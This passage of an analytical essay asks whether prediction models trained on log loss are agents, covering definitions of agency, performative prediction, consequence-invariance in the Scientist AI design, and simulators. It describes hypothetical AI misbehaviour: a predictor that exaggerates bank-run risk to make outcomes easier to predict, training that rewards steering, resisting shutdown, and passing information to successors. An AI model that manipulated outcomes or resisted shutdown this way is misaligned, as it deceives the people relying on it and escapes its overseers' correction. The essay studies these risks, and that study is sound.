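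The assumption is easier to defend for a network, because training reduced its log loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires only the right pattern of preferences, so the network need not calculate an expected score. The argument works if "agent" means any system that we can describe as maximizing expected utility.

### Every system maximizes some utility

That definition counts too many things as agents. Any system that follows a rule f, which turns an input c into an output, maximizes a utility that equals 1 when the output is f(c) and 0 otherwise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its shape is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) notes that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid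 utility functions that merely "overfit" what a system does.

Forecasting has a similar problem, because if we infer a system's beliefs from its reports, every forecaster counts as maximizing its expected log score, however inaccurate it is. For example, a broken program that announces a 95% chance of rain every day reports exactly what someone who believed in a 95% chance would report to maximize their expected score. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence of the network's beliefs other than its reports.

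Such evidence is hard to get from behaviour because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and models of the world. The resident who takes an umbrella might believe that the chance of rain is 75%. Someone with the same utilities who put the chance at 50% would also take one, since going without would then be worth 5 and carrying it is worth 6.

A good predictor is still a more interesting case than the rock, despite the triviality objection. A utility that lists the right output for every input is as long as the behaviour it describes, and it predicts nothing new. The log score is one short formula, and researchers can choose it before they look at what the network does. Combined with the training distribution, it predicted even the mistakes that Feder and Urbanke's transformers made on relabelled tokens. Saying that a trained predictor behaves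 like a maximizer of log score is therefore informative, but it leaves open whether having this utility is anything like having a goal.

### Preferences over reports and preferences over outcomes

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has utilities over states of the world, such as being soaked or staying dry, and the umbrella matters only because it changes which state occurs. The log score rates a report against what happened. A weather forecaster's announcement normally changes the score but not the chance of rain. Maximizing the score therefore determines what to announce but gives no reason to change anything else. The familiar argument that agents will seek power and resist shutdown requires utilities over states of the world.

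This separation holds only if the report does not influence the outcome. Once a forecaster has announced a 75% chance of rain, its log loss is lower if it rains than if it stays dry. If announcements could bring on rain, the same formula could reward causing it, as the next section discusses.

Some researchers treat probabilities as preferences. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines an agent's "epistemic utility" for an outcome as the log of the probability the agent assigns to it. In its example, a hungry agent assigns more probability to outcomes in which it obtains food, so its beliefs reveal its goal. Under this definition, a forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain would prefer rain to sunshine.

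The mathematics allows this reading. Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. For example, an agent whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it looks for a coat. Any bounded utility over observations can be written as log g plus a constant.

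A belief and a goal can therefore have the same formula, but they differ in what happens when the world doesn't match it. The creature keeps its distribution and changes its temperature to match, whereas pretraining adjusts the network's probabilities to match fixed text. If a network trained this way forecasts a 75% chance of rain, the forecast is evidence of how often it rained in the data, but not of a preference for rain.

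In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Patrick Butlin's test of agency, which counts a system as an agent if it can learn which of its outputs help it reach a goal over several steps. Butlin calls this usefulness "instrumental value". Under teacher forcing, the next context is the same whatever the network predicted, so no output has instrumental value for it to learn. Millière and Buckner think many systems fine-tuned on human preferences arguably pass the test. They also describe a looser account by Leonard Dung, in which accurate text prediction itself counts as an objective that a language model pursues.

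### Four tests applied to four systems

Other definitions of agency are also meant to exclude rocks but not animals. We can compare these definitions by applying them to a thermostat, a weather program trained on log loss, a chess engine that searches for winning moves, and a network trained on log loss to predict the moves in recorded chess games. The games come from players of every level, and the network receives their ratings as input.

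**Does a goal help to predict the system?** The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is useless for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a Bayesian comparison between two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one half. One describes the system as a device, a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent pursuing a goal. In the paper's experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under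 the device hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the border of agency, because the rule "heat when the room is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game go well without looking ahead. The intentional stance still suits this network, since "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its weights.

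By contrast, if we assumed that the chess predictor wanted to win, we would not expect it to predict beginners' blunders, which it does correctly. Describing it as reporting how often such players make each move accounts for both good and bad moves. A similar network trained only on grandmasters' games would look much more like an agent, even though its training rewarded only accurate probabilities. This is a weakness of judging a system only by what it does in familiar conditions.

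Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone replaces the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces generally does not once its weights are fixed.

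This definition partly supports calling a predictor an agent. If the scoring rule changed, training would produce a different forecaster, so the predictor and its training process together adapt to improve the score. Kenton and colleagues classify a similar component, called a critic, as a decision-maker. A critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and its utility is the accuracy of that prediction. In their example, another component acts on the critic's predictions, which therefore affect the world. They warn that a diagram that omits this second decision-maker would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Ordinary pretraining, by contrast, has no component that acts on the forecasts.

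In-context learning complicates the claim that a network with fixed weights cannot adapt. If a story mentions that a lever now opens a trapdoor instead of a gate, a language model will predict different actions for a character who knows this. But a pure predictor changes its forecast because the new information changes which text is likely. It does not need to compare the effects of different forecasts.

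MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted, in log loss, by assuming it pursues a particular goal. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. A predictor that gives each direction a probability of 50% loses 1 bit per move. The best predictor that assumes the mouse imperfectly pursues cheese loses an average of 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 1 bit.

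The measure is provably zero for any target that the system cannot affect. Suppose the weather program can announce ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and always announces the one with the best expected log score. Its goal-directedness is zero towards rain and log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) towards its own score, which is the highest value possible with ten options. The program is therefore either maximally goal-directed or not goal-directed at all, depending on whether we count its score as something in the world that it might pursue.

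MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of target. If the target is a system's own output, any deterministic system gets the maximum score, so they say measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very insightful. A low result isn't conclusive either, because the system may pursue something nobody thought to measure.

The chess predictor's measured goal-directedness towards winning is zero as long as nobody plays its moves. If a program samples moves from the predictor's forecasts and plays them, the combined system will probably win more often than random play would, so its measured goal-directedness will be above zero, even though the network's weights are the same. The purposeful pattern in the moves comes from the players whose games the network learned to predict.

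In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of LawZero's design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. For example, a scale can only display weights, but a language model with internet access can send emails. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. The researchers call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and they want to build one that is highly intelligent but has few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

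On this account, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log loss is not goal-directed, but one trained with double weight on one class is. A language model that predicts human text is not goal-directed relative to its training corpus, although instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily make it goal-directed.

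Suppose that training doubles a rain classifier's loss on wet days. The best forecast is then 2p/(1 + p), where p is the true chance of rain, so the classifier reports 86% when p is 75%. Ordinary log loss would produce the same classifier if every wet day appeared twice in the records. We can therefore call the classifier goal-directed relative to the real records and neutral relative to the altered ones. On this definition, whether a system is goal-directed depends on the data we compare it with, and developers can introduce a preference by choosing the training data, without changing the loss function.

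The extra weight also may not give the program a preference about the weather. It makes the program overstate the chance of rain, but the program does nothing to cause rain. The bias still matters for safety, because people or other programs may act on the forecast.

The researchers gave the thermostat's entries in the first two rows of the table below and the chess engine's entry in the last row. The other entries come from applying the researchers' definitions.

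| Test | Thermostat | Weather program | Chess engine | Chess-move predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance, as Orseau and colleagues formalize it | Borderline | Device | Agent | Device |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Agent only together with its designers | Agent only together with its training | Agent if its search takes changed rules into account | Agent only together with its training |
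| Measured goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Positive for room temperature | Zero for the weather, positive for its score | High for winning | Zero for winning, positive for its score |
| Three pillars (Fornasiere and colleagues) | Favours one temperature, but has few affordances and little intelligence | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |

The two predictors count as agents only if we include their training or treat their score as a goal. Neither choice is evidence that they favour any state of the world beyond the score. The thermostat is far less capable than an excellent weather forecaster, but it is more plausibly described as having a goal for the state of the world.

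### Sampling is not choosing the best token

So far the options have been probability distributions. When a language model writes, it seems to choose the next word instead. But plain sampling draws each word at random from the model's predicted distribution, rather than picking the model's best attempt at the right word.

Suppose a text continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. A program that samples from these probabilities matches the real text with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a program that always writes "tea" matches it with probability 0.6. If the utility were 1 for the right word and 0 for the wrong one, an expected-utility maximizer would always write "tea". It would randomize only between options it valued equally.

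A sampling program set to pick the most likely token does maximize this utility. But the network's probabilities are the same whether or not the program is set this way, so the setting isn't evidence of what the network prefers.

Sampling resembles the behaviour of an imperfect agent, but this doesn't show that the predictor is an agent, because the utility involved only restates the predictor's probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues model imperfect agents with a formula in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β · U), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks good options. If we set U to the log of the token's probability and β to 1, the formula gives exactly the sampling probabilities, and changing the temperature amounts to changing β. The same construction would make a loaded die an imperfect agent, with the highest utility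 assigned to the face it lands on most often.

### Keshet's argument about responsibility

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion about sampling as part of a larger argument:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that can bear commitments.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the ability to attribute actions to oneself.
3. This kind of agency is a form of free will, in the sense relevant to responsibility.
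4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and the ability to attribute actions to themselves, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment to a course of action.

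In the second premise, intentionality means being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to that person, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who makes a promise also understands it as their own and can later recognize that they kept or broke it. The third premise identifies free will with acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and does not require unpredictability.

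Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Keshet argues that pretraining captures statistical regularities in text and gives a network no access to what the words refer to. Adding images and sound helps only somewhat, because multimodal models still rely mainly on associations in text. Random sampling varies the output but doesn't make the model its author. Models that write out their reasoning may generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, but according to Keshet they don't recognize the candidates as competing reasons.

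Keshet answers four objections. In reply to Dennett, he accepts that treating a system as if it had beliefs can help us predict it, but denies that this makes the beliefs meaningful to the system. *Functionalists* hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This reply is incomplete, because causal roles also include how a system's internal states affect one another, which outputs alone cannot establish.

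*Compatibilists* hold that an action can be free even if prior causes determine it, provided that the process behind it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but argues that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a language model's outputs. However, a process governed by statistical correlations might still respond to reasons. Researchers can test this by changing the reasons given in a prompt and observing whether the output changes appropriately, and we can't predict the result just from the fact that the process is statistical. Keshet also requires a system to recognize reasons as reasons and to endorse its outputs, which would be much harder to test.

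The last objection is that language models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. A system that predicts text by many writers should behave like this, since the writers disagree. The example is good evidence that such a system has no moral commitments, though a system can pursue a goal without moral commitments.

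Even if the argument about moral responsibility succeeds, it doesn't settle whether a predictor is a decision-theoretic agent, because moral responsibility is a much stronger notion. A chess engine ranks winning above losing and selects moves for their effects, but nobody holds it morally responsible for them. A system that bears no responsibility could still resist shutdown if it had goals that shutdown would prevent it from achieving.

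### A training objective is not a description of the network

Keshet's fourth premise and the argument from log score both draw conclusions about a network from how it was trained. The blogger Scott Alexander criticizes this kind of inference in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), where he argues against the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors and so cannot really think.

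Alexander compares how people and language models were shaped at different levels. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction. Those genes build a brain that, according to the theory of predictive coding, learns largely by predicting its next sensations. For language models, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. Yet a person working on a mathematics problem isn't thinking about reproduction or the next sensation, and a monk can even choose celibacy, although evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

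As an example, he cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating such curves. The task is literally next-token prediction, but nobody could have worked out this mechanism from the training objective.

Millière and Buckner call the opposing inference the *redescription fallacy*. The inference is that since pretraining minimizes next-token error, a language model only predicts tokens. They object that developers train most models further for other purposes, and that a learning objective doesn't fully describe what the resulting system does. Only the second objection applies to base models.

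This criticism weakens the case for agency as much as the case against it. If evolution's objective doesn't show that people want as many descendants as possible, then the log-loss objective doesn't show that a network wants a high log score. The criticism also doesn't affect the theorem about log loss, which concerns a network's outputs and not the mechanism that produces them.

Alexander's comparison with people makes it plausible that prediction can produce something like thought, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that prediction alone produces drives. Evolution favoured genes for their effects in the world, such as helping people find food and raise children, and human drives plausibly come from that selection. Pretraining on existing text does not reward a model for its effects in the world. A company that selects models for profit, or trains them further with rewards for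 results, is doing something closer to evolution.

Studying trained networks is a more direct way to find out. Othello-GPT, a real counterpart to the chess-move predictor, is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a square, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that it relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent method. According to Millière and Buckner, there is no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a way to win.

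## Whether a predictor has a reason to influence what it predicts

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about a bank, an election or traffic can change what it predicts, because people respond to it. A forecaster can then lower its log loss either by predicting the world more accurately or by making the world easier to predict. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about this worry in his 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which people argue about whether a powerful prediction machine will start making self-fulfilling prophecies, although its only task is to be accurate.

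### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to Oskar Morgenstern, the economist behind the utility theorem. He argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome, so economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible. Some performative predictions help make themselves true, as when a video site expects a visitor to like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Others help make themselves false, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

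Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to this kind of pessimism in 1954. Let R(q) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast q. A forecast is *self-consistent* if R(q) = q, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. The three economists showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. The graph starts on or above the diagonal line R(q) = q because R(0) cannot be negative. It ends on or below that line because R(1) cannot exceed 1, so it must meet the line somewhere.

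Self-consistent forecasts can also exist when R jumps. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run this month. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 2%. If it is 30% or more, they get nervous and the chance is 60%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) |
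|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

Forecasts of 2% and 60% are both self-consistent. If depositors reacted the other way, perhaps because a high forecast prompted a government rescue, no forecast would be self-consistent.

In ordinary forecasting, the entropy is fixed and a forecaster can reduce only the KL divergence. Here the forecast also determines the entropy. The newspaper is equally honest whether it publishes 2% or 60%, but its expected loss is much lower if it publishes 2%, because calm depositors are more predictable than nervous ones.

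Suppose the newspaper has always published 60%. A forecast of 2% looks bad on the resulting records, with an expected loss of 3.40 bits. If the newspaper published it anyway, depositors would calm down and the loss would fall to 0.14 bits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call doing better on existing data *learning*, and doing better by changing the data *steering*. The framework comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, which sets out two standards for a predictor. A *performatively stable* predictor is the best one for the data that its own use produces, as both 2% and 60% are here. A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it, as only 2% does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

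Calibration doesn't reveal which outcome a forecaster has brought about. If the newspaper publishes 60% every month, runs happen in 60% of months and the newspaper is perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can meet a demanding form of calibration on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest loss of any predictor in the class under comparison.

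### What scoring rules reward when forecasts have effects

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this without saying so, though McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption that predictions don't influence outcomes. They consider an expert, human or AI, who knows how the world will react to each possible report and picks the one with the highest expected score. Such an expert has a reason to prefer some self-consistent forecasts to others, and usually has a reason to be dishonest.

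A small shift away from a self-consistent forecast hardly increases the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at that forecast. But the shift also changes the probability of the event, and the entropy can change in proportion to the shift. When it does, a small enough shift in the right direction lowers the entropy by more than it raises the KL divergence, so the expected log loss falls.

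Oesterheld and colleagues have their own bank-run example, in which the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast:

R(q) = q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected log loss, 0.47 bits, because a run with a 90% chance of happening is as predictable as one with a 10% chance. Announcing about 97% has the lowest expected loss, 0.36 bits, even though the chance of a run is then about 94%. An expert who cared only about log loss would therefore exaggerate the danger and probably cause a run that a forecast of 10% would probably have prevented.

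Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and some other report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, a self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never the best report. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using a score based on squared error. The average distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

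A better scoring rule can solve only part of the problem. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a rule can be designed to make the best report as close to honest as desired. But such a rule has to penalize errors near some probabilities far more heavily than errors near others, so an AI trained on it might predict badly where the penalties are small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee nearly honest reports for every reaction of a given strength. Even in the two-outcome case, a rule that ensures near-honesty favours either the highest or the lowest of several self-consistent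 forecasts.

These results describe an expert who already chooses reports for their effect on the score. They don't show that training on log loss produces such an expert.

### Which kinds of training reward steering

In ordinary pretraining, the text exists before the network makes its first prediction. If the text contains old records of bank runs, training scores every possible forecast against those same records. The network therefore cannot lower its training loss by changing people's behaviour.

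Published forecasts can affect later ones if developers collect the results and train again. Suppose the bank's earlier records show a run in 25% of months. The newspaper publishes 25%, the chance of a run drops to 2%, and the next round of training produces a forecast of 2%. If the records had shown 35%, the chance would have risen to 60%, and the forecast would have settled there. In both cases, training fits the data from the previous round without ever comparing a future where a run is unlikely with one where it is likely.

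Oesterheld and colleagues consider it safer to improve the forecast in steps, each of which treats the outcome probabilities as fixed, than to maximize the score directly. Under suitable conditions, this process settles on a self-consistent forecast that depends on incidental factors such as the starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give one set of conditions, which includes a limit on how much the data change when the predictor changes.

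Retraining can still make the world more predictable even if the predictor never compares possible futures. Suppose a music service names one of two songs as the next hit, choosing at random in proportion to how often each was the hit in the previous round. When it names song A, A becomes the hit 99% of the time and song B becomes the hit the other 1%. B always becomes the hit when named. If each song starts with a 50% share of the hits, B's share rises to about 82% after 100 rounds and approaches 100% in the long run, making the hits perfectly predictable. An observer might conclude that the service was steering listeners towards B, although it only copied the frequencies from each previous round.

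Selecting predictors by their results after publication does reward steering. If a company tries one version of the bank forecaster in each of several towns and keeps the version with the lowest loss, it will keep the one that publishes 2%. In the smooth example, it would keep the one that exaggerates and helps cause runs. Reinforcement learning systematically rewards steering in the same way if the reward depends on events that the output influences, even if the reward is just the log score.

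Training methods differ in whether their updates account for a prediction's effect on the outcome. An ordinary gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, holds the data fixed and measures how a different forecast would have scored on them. Reinforcement learning tries outputs and strengthens those followed by higher reward, including reward that came from changing the outcome. People disagreed online about Demski's story partly because they imagined different kinds of training. Those who expected no manipulation had in mind training on a fixed dataset, while others imagined a machine that learned from how its published predictions turned out.

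### Preparing for later tokens

Pretraining does make networks look ahead in the sense that a transformer's activations at one token are often useful for predicting later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines why this happens.

One possibility, which Wu and colleagues call the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, is that whatever helps the network predict the next token also happens to help it predict later ones. The other is *pre-caching*, in which the network computes something now that is useful only later. Training can produce pre-caching because the loss at a later position depends on computations at earlier positions, so the gradient adjusts those too.

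The researchers built an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. At each position the network receives a random number and usually just has to repeat it, but occasionally it has to output the sum of a complicated function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. A small network can easily compute the function for each number as it arrives, but has difficulty computing it for all ten at once. The researchers found the function's value in the network's activations as soon as each number arrived, even though it was irrelevant to the output at that position.

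They then trained *myopic* networks by blocking the part of the gradient that runs from later losses to earlier computations. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the myopic network's error was more than 300 times the ordinary network's.

The result was different on ordinary text, where a small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier computations came from breadcrumbs. Among models of up to 2.8 billion weights, myopic training raised the loss more in larger ones, which suggests that they do more pre-caching.

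Pre-caching lowers later losses by storing useful information, without influencing which text comes next, so it isn't steering. Suppose a story can continue with "tea" or "coffee", each with probability 1/2, and the text after "tea" is much easier to predict. Shifting probability towards "tea" would raise the network's loss at this position. It would not lower any later loss, because under teacher forcing the next context contains whichever word the author wrote. Storing information now that will be useful after either word does help. The gradient can therefore train the network to prepare internally for later tokens, but it gives the network no reason to distort its current forecast to make later tokens easier to predict.

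Preparation can still slightly worsen the current forecast, because it uses some of the network's limited capacity. Wu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 that could use the normal model's stored computations and did not need to prepare anything itself. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

Favouring "tea" would pay if developers rewarded a model for how predictable its own rollouts were, but pretraining never applies that reward.

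### Consequence-invariance

This difference between kinds of training is why Scientist AI has a rule against rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues extend the rule to forbid choosing between saved versions of the network by their accuracy after deployment, which is what the company with several towns did.

They also define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no preference between futures. Consider every relabelling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and maps each event to one with the same prior probability. For example, σ might swap heads and tails on a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, together with everything that depends on the toss. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such relabelling,

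Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here x is the context of a question and y is the statement whose probability the predictor estimates. If a fair coin toss decides which of two laboratories gets a grant, and nothing else distinguishes their chances, a predictor that gives one laboratory a 60% chance violates the condition.

The proof that an exact Bayesian posterior satisfies the condition is short. Let P₀ be the prior and D the dataset. The posterior's answer to the relabelled question is

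P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D)

The dataset lies in the past, so relabelling doesn't change it. Relabelling also preserves prior probabilities, so the numerator equals P₀(y, x, D) and the denominator equals P₀(x, D). Their ratio is P₀(y | x, D), the posterior probability for the original question.

A predictor that answers every question with the same number is also consequence-invariant, so the property does not imply accuracy. Real networks will almost certainly lack it during training, because their errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it of the training process instead, meaning that relabelling equally probable futures must not change the loss or the probability of any update. They concede that the requirement is strong and that behavioural tests can hardly certify it.

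### The random walk

They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The predictor publishes the chance that the next step goes right. Any published number between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent, and a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. To keep the marker near +5, it would publish 75% whenever the marker was left of +5 and 25% whenever it was right of +5.

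Consequence-invariance rules this out. Swapping left and right turns a forecast of q at position z into a forecast of 1 − q at position −z. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

An invariant predictor has to publish 50% at position 0. If it publishes 75% at +3, it has to publish 25% at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5, so it can't pull the marker towards +5 from every position.

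Bengio and colleagues point out that the condition doesn't protect a symmetric target. A predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0 passes because it treats left and right alike. A predictor that pulls the marker towards +5 from the right half of the line and towards −5 from the left half also passes, provided it publishes 50% at 0.

The protection also depends on the prior. The example assumes that all forecasts the predictor might publish are equally probable in advance. If the prior instead assigns probability 1 to the predictor publishing the forecasts that keep the marker near +5, left and right are no longer interchangeable, and the exact posterior gives those forecasts. It still counts as consequence-invariant, although publishing its answers steers the marker to +5. Bengio and colleagues accept that any definition that the exact posterior always satisfies must depend on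 the prior in this way.

A variant of the example gives stronger protection. The positions form a circle, and after deployment someone shifts the marker by a random amount, so it is equally likely to be at any position. Relabelling the random shift makes all positions interchangeable without changing any forecast. An invariant predictor therefore can't drive the marker towards any particular position.

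Many real choices have no such symmetry. In the newspaper example, a relabelling that swapped the 2% and 60% forecasts could not map runs to runs, because runs have different probabilities after the two forecasts. It also could not map runs after the low forecast to quiet months after the high one, because those quiet months have a 40% chance. Consequence-invariance therefore doesn't determine which forecast to publish. It protects most when there are many equally probable alternatives that the system's language can describe.

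### Asking about each possible forecast

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as a dilemma. An estimator that ignores the effects of its forecasts will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for them may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

Their way out is to ask a different question. Instead of asking for the chance of a run, the surrounding software asks what the chance would be if the system published a particular number q. In the bank example, the right answer is 2% for every q below 30% and 60% for every other q. Each question has one correct answer, and giving it doesn't commit the system to publishing anything. The software then looks for numbers that satisfy

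q = Q(run | the system publishes q)

and finds 2% and 60%. Bengio and colleagues require the software to choose between such candidates by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If no candidate is self-consistent, the software can publish the number with the smallest gap between forecast and outcome. If the bank's depositors reacted the other way, that number would be 30%, which leads to a 2% chance of a run.

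Critics on AI safety forums object that a system which predicts as if its words had no effect will be inaccurate, because people ask for predictions in order to act on them. The objection is strong against earlier designs that forecast a world in which nobody reads the forecast. For example, if the chance of a bank run were 35% without a forecast, such a system would publish 35%, and publishing it would raise the true chance to 60%. The objection is weaker against a system that is asked what would happen after each possible forecast, because those questions take the forecast's effects into account.

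But the objection arises again because most of the forecasts that the software queries the predictor about have never been published, so the data contain little evidence of how people would react to them. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. However, depositors may react differently in a small trial than they would to a system that everyone trusts, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such questions accurately as an open problem.

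Another objection is that the system could pass information to its successors through its effects on the world, which later become training data. Bengio and colleagues allow observed results into the dataset for a later training run. Within each run the dataset is fixed, so training doesn't reward the Predictor for shaping future data. But drift like the music service's remains possible over many runs. If developers also keep the designs whose published forecasts proved most accurate, they again select for steering, even if every run follows the rules.

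The critics are also right that when several forecasts are self-consistent, choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy. Bengio and colleagues accept this and assign the choice to the software outside the Predictor. The Predictor's task then includes no preference about bank runs, but the complete system does choose between futures, and its choice is only as good as its criteria and the Predictor's estimates of harm. If a designer told the software to publish the self-consistent forecast with the lowest expected log loss, the system would steer towards whichever future is easiest to predict.

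## How a predictor can simulate agents

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor estimates probabilities and separate software chooses what to publish. An ordinary language model has no component that chooses between futures. The sampling program draws each token at random, yet the text can show a character weighing the consequences of every move. *Simulators* offers an account of whose aims the character's behavior reflects.

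### The rule and the characters

In the essay, janus compares the trained function to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a room full of people changes from one moment to the next. Some of the people have plans, but the laws apply equally to them, to people with opposite plans, and to rocks. In a language model, the context corresponds to the present state of the room, and each sampled token advances it by one step. The function is the *simulator*, and the people, rocks or conversations that appear in a rollout are *simulacra*.

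The essay then proposes a *prediction orthogonality thesis*: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's power. Lowering the loss need not make the characters better at getting what they want. For example, many stories end with an ambitious villain undone by overconfidence, so a good predictor will sometimes have the villain make a fatal mistake. Characters can also disappear when the scene changes, and one story can contain several characters whose aims conflict.

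The writer Gwern says that people who use such a model for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus replies that an agent that valued correct prediction would also steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to become a better predictor, and resist being switched off. Training on fixed text does not encourage any of this behavior, because it never rewards an output for its consequences.

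The comparison with physics is weak because the physical state of a room includes every brain in it, so applying the laws of physics doesn't require inferring what anyone is thinking. A network's context contains only words. To continue a scene well, the network has to infer what each person knows and wants, so some of the thinking we would credit to a character must happen in the network.

### Inferring an author and playing a part

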